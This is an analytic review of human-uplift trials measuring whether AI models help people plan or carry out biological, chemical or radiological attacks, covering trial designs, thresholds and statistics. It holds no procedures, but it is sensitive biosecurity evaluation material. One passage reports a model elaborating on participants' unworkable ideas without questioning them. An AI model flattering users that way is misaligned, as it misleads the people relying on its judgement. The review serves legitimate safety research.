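Amazon responded to the radiological result by updating its content moderation and adding training data to reduce the model's help in that area. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again, but they give no sample size or scores for the second test.

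### Does the result satisfy the rule?

Gupta and colleagues record the radiological domain as having passed, which under their rule requires uplift in both new and revised plans. In their text, they report a significant improvement only in new plans, on technical measures, and their main recommendation for the domain is to investigate that kind of uplift. They don't name a measure on which revised plans also passed, so a reader has to find one in their chart of individual measures to confirm the result.

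Requiring uplift in both new and revised plans is questionable, because an attacker who can use the model to write a much better plan from scratch doesn't also need it to improve an old one. The requirement also makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. In the chemical domain, the model improved revised plans on security measures, but this did not count as material uplift because new plans did not also improve.

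Another weakness of the comparison for revised plans is that nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement could come partly from the four extra hours and a second look, so the chemical result is harder to attribute to the model. The lack of material uplift in biology is slightly more reassuring, because those participants had the extra time too.

The biology result still does not rule out uplift. Gupta and colleagues compared 49 new plans made with the model to 90 made without it. If they corrected for ten measures, each comparison had to meet the 0.5% significance level. The trial would then have had an 80% chance of detecting uplift only if the model lifted the average participant above about three-quarters of the control group. It could have missed a smaller improvement.

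The 10% cut-off also works badly for unlikely events. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivery, so the model could have improved that chance by at most seven percentage points. Even a sevenfold increase, from 1% to 7%, would have missed a ten-point cut-off. The same experts' estimates for mass casualties were even lower. Biology could have met the cut-off only on other measures, such as the accuracy of a particular stage or the security experts' estimates.

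Changing the cut-off would therefore affect the domains differently. At 5%, the biological delivery measure could pass, but only if the average without the model were 2% or less. The chemical domain would still fail unless new plans also showed a significant improvement. At 20%, the radiological domain could hardly pass on whole-plan estimates. Technical experts gave revised radiological plans a 17% chance of delivery and a 16% chance of causing mass casualties, so neither could have risen by 20 points. Security experts gave new plans 21% and 20%, so these measures could pass only if the control group's averages were almost zero. The radiological finding would then depend on the scores for individual stages.

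Gupta and colleagues based the bars for reliability on historical data, which also led to odd results. Of 387 chemical plots in a database of past incidents, about 55% led to the use of a weapon, so a chemical plan needed a 55% chance of delivery to pass. Only three of 42 radiological plots did, so a radiological plan needed just 7%. The radiological plans therefore passed with 23%, while the chemical plans failed with 11%, which would have been enough to pass the radiological bar. This criterion also has no control group, so it shows how good the experts thought the plans were but not how much the model had contributed.

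Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants in the text, but the groups in their results table add up to 531, and they do not explain the difference. They may have excluded four people from one count or made a mistake in one of the figures. The table's totals for plans made with the model match its group sizes, so an error in the table would most likely be in the groups that used only the search engine. Four people are less than 1% of the sample and would probably not change the findings, but readers cannot check this.

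The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the plans. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' estimates are projections that researchers could never ethically test in full. The trial measured whether the model helped people write plans that experts found more convincing. A model that writes fluently might raise the experts' scores without making an attack more likely to work.

Amazon also tested its own model, under a rule its staff had helped write, before deciding whether to release it. Outside specialists and blind grading reduce the room for bias, and the finding of uplift was unwelcome to the company. Gupta and colleagues say they set the criteria in advance, but they cite no public registration that would let others confirm this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for both registration and explicit disclosure when an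 AI company supports a study of its own product.

### Describing uplift or deciding on it

Romero-Severson and colleagues would object to a rule like Amazon's. After running their laboratory study, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would prefer researchers to record the mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the model.

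In early trials by Romero-Severson and colleagues, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants also found its interruptions distracting. A success rate would not have revealed either problem. The researchers suggest that developers could use such findings to design safeguards, for example by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment.

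One proposed rule of thumb for the size of a trial is that the group with the model should have about as many people as the number of attempts a determined attacker would make. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, that means about 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Researchers would need about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%.

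Romero-Severson and colleagues defend their approach partly by saying that regulators and designers do not currently use these studies for "go/no-go" decisions. Amazon's study is a counterexample, since the company used the results to decide what to change before release. A developer with a capability threshold has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and a detailed description of how people used the model is not enough to determine that.

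Their objection is stronger against significance tests than against decision rules in general. A developer could set a limit on uplift in advance and compare it with the trial's confidence interval. If the whole interval is below the limit, the trial supports ruling out that the model has crossed the threshold. If the whole interval is above it, the model has crossed the threshold. If the limit falls inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive, and the rule should specify what the developer will do. The observations would still help explain the result and choose safeguards.

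Neither approach solves the problem that uplift studies are slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a laboratory study takes weeks or months to design, approve, run and interpret, and they do not think developers can repeat one for every release. They propose that a consortium run one or more large trials to find out exactly where AI helps people, then use the findings to build benchmark tasks that developers can give to each new model.

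## What have uplift trials in biology found?

In the most recent trials, people who used AI models wrote better plans for biological work than people who had only the internet. No large trial has yet shown that novices with a model finish more of the work in a laboratory. The only large laboratory trial published so far tested models from mid-2025, and so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

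### Plans written with early models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024) reports one of the first trials, which used models from the summer of 2023. Thirty-six people with varying levels of expertise planned a fictional attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two chatbots as well. Graders found no significant difference between the groups' plans. One chatbot's users did slightly worse than the internet-only group, and the other's did slightly better. Both chatbots still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered the participants.

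OpenAI avoided that problem in its 2024 study by supplying a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. The experts gained more, which would count against thresholds that focus on novices, but the study was too small to establish that the two groups differed.

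By 2025 the gains in planning trials looked much larger. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. One group used the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, while the control group had only basic internet resources. Anthropic chose this baseline because the internet is the most accessible alternative.

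The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had concluded from its threat models that a fivefold gain would add significant risk. If a model made each real attacker five times as likely to succeed, it would add four successful attacks for every one that would have happened anyway.

The fivefold cut-off is harder to apply to this trial because a plan's score does not measure its chance of working. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may be as certain to fail as one that earns 25%. In an earlier trial, Anthropic found that even the best plan written with its model contained mistakes that would have ruined a real attempt. The cut-off was also out of reach, since five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not wait for a fivefold gain. Its *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model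 had reached the threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran the first large trial to test whether this kind of help carries over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

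The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-generated search summaries for the second group. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

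Participants attempted five harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. They received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as the main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models gave no detectable advantage on this measure.

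The results for single tasks were more favourable to the models. People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

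The cell culture result warrants caution. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and so reaches significance more easily than a two-sided test. They did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each measured a separate skill. The comparison of regular attenders also leaves out 25 randomly assigned participants, and having a chatbot might affect who keeps attending. The six-day difference is somewhat stronger evidence because it comes from the whole sample.

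Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with AI was ahead on 21. In a statistical model of this progress, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Many of the participants who benefited therefore got further but still failed. This could matter if an attacker has more than eight weeks, since someone who reaches the last step may eventually complete it, but the extra progress doesn't help an attacker who never does.

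The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and its members include the three companies whose models the participants used. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main measure in advance, and graders did not know which group each participant was in, which left little room for a sponsor's preferences to affect the result. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success on a core task because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original one. They made this change before they knew who had been in which group.

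### When almost everyone fails

The trial had only nine successes in total, so two more in the group with AI would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were too high, and so few novices succeeded that the trial lost most of its ability to detect a difference.

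Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17.5%). Even if the models had doubled the number of novices who could do this work, the trial would probably not have found a statistically significant effect.

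Whether the trial can rule out unacceptable uplift depends on how the developer states its limit. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so a developer that would not tolerate a doubling cannot rule one out. A fivefold increase, the multiple that worried Anthropic, is well outside the interval. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the groups, so a developer with a ten-point limit, like the one in Amazon's rule, could conclude that these models were below it.

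Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly describes the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect. That conclusion is sound for the participants, period and models studied. The trial had too few successes to establish the broader claim that AI does not help novices in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model that combines the results of all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. For all three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

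This second ratio is above one even though fewer people in the AI group finished the core tasks. Few people completed the whole sequence, so the Bayesian model's estimate for it also draws on results from single tasks, where successes were more common. This is reasonable if AI affects the tasks in similar ways, but less so if it helps people with some tasks and misleads them on others. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should carry less weight than the measure they registered.

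The gain of 1.4 times is for a single task, and gains can multiply across tasks. If a model had that effect on each of three independent tasks, a novice would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence does not suggest that gains multiplied this way in 2025, although its interval does not rule it out. Because gains can multiply, the upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task does not limit what AI could add to a whole project.

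The trial also left out some obstacles an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the separate tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The trial only partly supports the conclusion many readers drew from it, that people need practical skill to turn a chatbot's knowledge into a finished experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a movement by watching it than by reading about it. But cell culture, which seemed to depend most on manual skill, was the one task where novices did well even without AI, with more than half of the control group succeeding.

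The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On one core task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. This was also the task they completed less often than the control group.

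*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, examines that task more closely, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on a planning stage that involves no laboratory work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly four in five people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory.

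The notebooks show, however, that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, including the correct materials, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used incorrect materials in their last attempt, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implies.

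The 41% success rate probably overestimates how well everyone else would have done with a correct plan. People who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. But if all 60 had started from a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Better advice on a single stage might have doubled the success rate without improving anyone's practical skill.

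According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is a fair inference from the transcripts, but no one has tested it on people. Participants would still have to recognise good advice, ask for it at the right moment and carry it out.

Hong and colleagues found no group for whom the models worked especially well. In cell culture, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed, and neither were people who uploaded more images for the models to examine. Four in ten never uploaded any. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it was helping less. This is a good reason to be wary of any study that measures uplift by asking people how much a model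 helped.

### What has happened with newer models

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Cost is part of the reason, but time seems to be the bigger obstacle. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial took a team of four more than a year, though METR expects later trials to go faster now that researchers know more about running them.

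The more recent evidence comes from planning trials that AI developers run themselves with trained biologists. Anthropic published two in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

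Twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical errors. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts when it did the task by itself, so the biologists do not seem to have added much.

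Comparisons between the models are less reliable. A group that used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors, or 10% of the possible total. This rule is clearer than the fivefold multiple because it is possible to reach. But an average is a poor guide to how many protocols might work. Suppose that all 18 errors are equally likely and that making one does not affect the chance of making another. At Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 errors, about one protocol in 3,700 would have none. At Mythos Preview's average of 4.3, about one in 140 would have none, which is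 more than 20 times as many, although the average fell by only a third. At Anthropic's cut-off the figure would be about one in seven, so by the time a model reached it, a fair number of trained biologists could write a protocol with no fatal mistake. Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

In the second trial, ten PhD-level biologists developed scenarios for a biological catastrophe. All ten had access to Mythos Preview, so graders had to judge how much of each plan's quality came from the model. They did not rate any plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They considered the results similar to those for earlier models. They also noticed that when someone proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise.

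Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The company found that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic reported another 16-hour exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, with 16 people in each of two scenarios. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above three out of ten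 for feasibility.

These estimates suggest that the model saves trained people a lot of time. They are weaker evidence than a comparison with people working without it would be, particularly given how opinions changed during the Active Site trial. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would put a model above it. He doubts that this method would give warning before a model crossed the threshold.

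Even a clear laboratory result would have to be translated into an estimate of real-world risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a human-caused outbreak being twice as likely. Although this is only a forecast, the smaller increase suggests that they expected other obstacles to keep much of the laboratory gain from raising the risk.

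### Why a better plan may not become a better experiment

The table compares the main trials that had a control group. It includes the small study at Los Alamos but leaves out Amazon's trial, which used a more complicated design.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Baseline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed experience | Two models from summer 2023 | Internet | Quality of a plan | No significant difference |
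| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD biologists and 50 students | GPT-4 | Internet | Accuracy out of 10 | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Claude Opus 4 | Internet | Score for a plan | 63% with the model, 25% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 laboratory novices | OpenAI's o1 | Internet | Completing a laboratory task within two attempts | 4 of 5 with the model, 3 of 5 without |
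| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 laboratory novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Internet | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model, 6 without | Claude Mythos Preview | Internet | Quality of a protocol | Significantly better with the model, but 4.3 critical errors on average |

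Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and the Active Site trial both included Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the different results. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a 2.5-fold gain would fall just inside the intervals that Hong and colleagues report for their main result and for a typical task. But Anthropic's figure is a ratio of scores and theirs is a ratio of success rates, and the two kinds of ratio can differ greatly.

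Planning trials can understate or overstate uplift, because graders give plans partial credit but an experiment succeeds only if every essential step works. Suppose a procedure has ten essential steps, and a novice gets each one right 75% of the time. The novice's average score is 75%, but only 5.6% of attempts succeed. A model that raises the novice's accuracy on each step to 80% adds five points to the score but almost doubles the success rate, to 10.7%. If a different model helped the novice get nine steps right every time but left them unable to do the tenth, the score would rise to 90% and no attempt would succeed.

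Planning trials are also short. When people have two days, a model that finds and summarises information quickly gives them a large advantage. Over eight weeks, people without a model have time to search, watch videos and learn from failed attempts. The cell culture results fit this explanation, since the clearest benefit there was speed. Saving a week matters little to an attacker with a year to spare, but more to one who would lose patience or risk discovery.

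Mistakes also have different consequences. A grader may overlook an error in a fluent plan or deduct a point for it. In the laboratory, the same error can stop the work, but it also shows the participant that something is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training are better at questioning a model's answer and asking the right follow-up questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based tests, which involve no practical work.

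Trained biologists could plausibly gain more than novices from the same model in a laboratory, because they would catch more of its errors and already have the practical skills. But they would also need less help, which could make their gain smaller. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists.

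## Do benchmark scores predict human uplift?

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much people gain from a model. In studies that measure both, people using a model usually do worse than the model does alone. Sometimes they do better, and in one large trial they did worse than people without a model. Nobody appears to have published a tested method for converting a score into uplift.

### Novices and the benchmark's own questions

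The closest comparison in biology is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people tasks from eight benchmarks that developers normally use to test models. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, each under just one of these conditions. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with model access could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

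Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, rose slightly more, by a factor of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had an expert average. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts without models. Part of the novices' lead may come from extra time, since they could spend up to 90 minutes per question and the experts got 15 to 30.

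On most of the benchmarks, the best model did better alone than the novices did with models.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench (general biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

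Novices did slightly worse on the molecular biology test than on Humanity's Last Exam, although the models scored more than twice as high on it. A developer who had only the models' scores would have expected the novices to do far better on the molecular biology test. The novices' result on Humanity's Last Exam is uncertain, however, because only one person attempted each of the 18 questions and a few participants found some of them online.

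Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices scored lower than the models because they relied on them too little. Most participants (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may discard the right one after checking it, although checking is usually sensible. Refusals do not seem to explain the gap, since nearly 90% of the people with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

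Models gave people no detectable advantage on one benchmark, a long virology task. People scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups a published paper that was central to the task, so the group without models needed them less. A model's score could not have predicted this result, because uplift also depends on what people can achieve without the model.

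### How a right answer gets lost

A medical trial found a much larger gap between models and their users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used ten scenarios written by doctors to test whether 1,298 UK adults could work out what might be wrong with a patient and what the patient should do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

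When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

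Conversations went wrong at two points. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of them, partly because users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In about half of the conversations where a relevant condition did come up, the user still didn't give a correct final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

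Standard tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matching a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated patients played by another model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

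The gap may be smaller for a determined attacker, who would have much more reason to describe a problem carefully and keep asking than participants paid £2.25 to think about an imaginary illness. But a motivated novice may still not know which details matter or which of two plausible suggestions is correct. The results are also limited to models from 2024.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found similar problems with ordinary questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It compared people working alone, people working with a model, and the model by itself on 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

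In some conversations, users got the answer wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear answer in 64% of these conversations. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out a fact needed to solve the problem. Only 34% of all conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user repeating the question accurately, getting an answer and submitting it.

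The gap between the two models also narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b when the models worked alone. Its users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's users if they went straight to the model, and 5 points higher if they had first tried the question themselves. A developer that saw a new model score 25 points higher on a benchmark could therefore greatly overestimate how much better people would do with it.

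For individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy when working alone and its users' improvement was only about 0.27, so the model's accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in how much people improved. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because a limited number of people answered each question. When Chang and colleagues required the models to reply with a single letter, the models' scores differed from their users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely, as they would in a chat.

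### Help that a single answer misses

A benchmark score can also understate what people get from a model. In the ChatBench study by Chang and colleagues, users of Llama-3.1-8b did better than the model alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. The researchers also examined conversations in which a user correctly answered a question that a model almost always got wrong by itself. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the user asked. In others, the user noticed the model's mistake and corrected it.

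In the biology study, the models' advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task, according to Scale Labs, the part of the data company Scale AI that ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers. The scores of novices with models rose on most benchmarks as they kept working, while those of the control group barely changed. With more time, a person can return to a model with a failed attempt or ask a second model to check the first. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models added 37 percentage points to the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, although the interval is very wide (6 to 67 points).

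These results weaken the case for using a low benchmark score to rule out human uplift. Better elicitation would narrow the gap, but the test would still leave out what the user already knows.

For laboratory work, the larger omission is that none of Zhang and colleagues' tasks required physical skill. Hong and colleagues found no detectable advantage from models of about the same age on their main laboratory measure, so even a large gain on a benchmark's own questions may be a poor predictor of whether novices will finish an experiment.

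### When the user is an expert

A model can help novices more with one task and experts more with another, even if its score on each step is the same. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time. A novice who gets 10% of steps right alone and cannot spot the model's mistakes reaches 80% with its help. An expert who gets 70% right alone and corrects half of the model's mistakes reaches 90%. On a one-step task, the novice gains 70 percentage points and the expert gains 20. But on a task that requires five correct steps in a row, the novice's chance of finishing rises from almost zero to 33%, while the expert's rises from 17% to 59%, so the expert gains more.

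Most studies outside biology have found larger gains from AI for less experienced workers, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own trial, run at METR, tested highly experienced workers. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on large public projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. Tasks took about two hours on average, and when AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

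Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Models of that period already did well on software benchmarks, and earlier trials with artificial programming tasks had found that AI reduced completion times by 21% and 56%. Becker and colleagues point out that artificial tasks are usually self-contained and require little background knowledge. The developers in their study worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards enforced by other contributors. They caution that the result does not show that AI is unhelpful in other settings.

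The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. METR (2025) considers the slowdown less robust than the finding that people are bad at judging how AI affects their speed.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones used newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers (between 38% shorter and 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (between 15% shorter and 9% longer). Both intervals include zero change. The estimate for the returning developers moved toward a speedup, as rising benchmark scores would suggest, but METR warns that the new data are unreliable.

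The main problem is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some would not join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

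METR believes these problems probably hid some of the benefit, since the missing people and tasks were often those that AI would help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a separate analysis of the data, estimated a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure to see how much selection might matter, so this is not a best estimate.

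A trial can therefore underestimate uplift because a model has become useful. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing the tasks themselves, as Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. METR is considering this, along with shorter experiments and higher pay. But choosing the tasks will not help if the people who gain most from AI refuse to join a control group.

### What a valid prediction would need

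*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate human uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would run uplift trials on some models, then find the formula combining benchmark scores that best matched the results. A developer could use this formula to estimate the uplift from a new model, and run another trial only as a spot check or if the estimate passed a set limit. This would save a great deal of time, but the paper does not include a fitted formula.

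There are too few published data to establish a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues collected results from existing trials, including a biology task on which Anthropic reported uplift with three of its models. People using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as the control group, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. Uplift rose with each newer model, as it should if benchmark scores predict uplift. But a formula with three adjustable weights can fit any three results perfectly. A model's release date would also seem to predict uplift in this series, because almost everything about the models improved over time.

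Results for the same model can also vary between trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the model a ratio of 2.1 on a planning task, but its later report on Claude 4 gave the same model 1.5 on the same kind of task. That difference is about as large as the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 on the other task. Any formula based on such small trials would partly fit noise.

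A convincing test would give the same tasks to people alone, to the model alone, and to people using the model. It would test several generations of models at the same time, with participants from the same population. Otherwise, people's growing skill with chatbots could look like an improvement in the models. Researchers would use the older models' results to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, publish its prediction for the newest model, and only then look at that model's trial results.

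No published study appears to meet these conditions. Bean and colleagues and Chang and colleagues measured the same tasks in all three ways, but the first study tested only three models and the second only two, and neither followed successive generations. Zhang and colleagues used dangerous-capability benchmarks but let participants combine several models, so their results do not include a separate uplift figure for each model.

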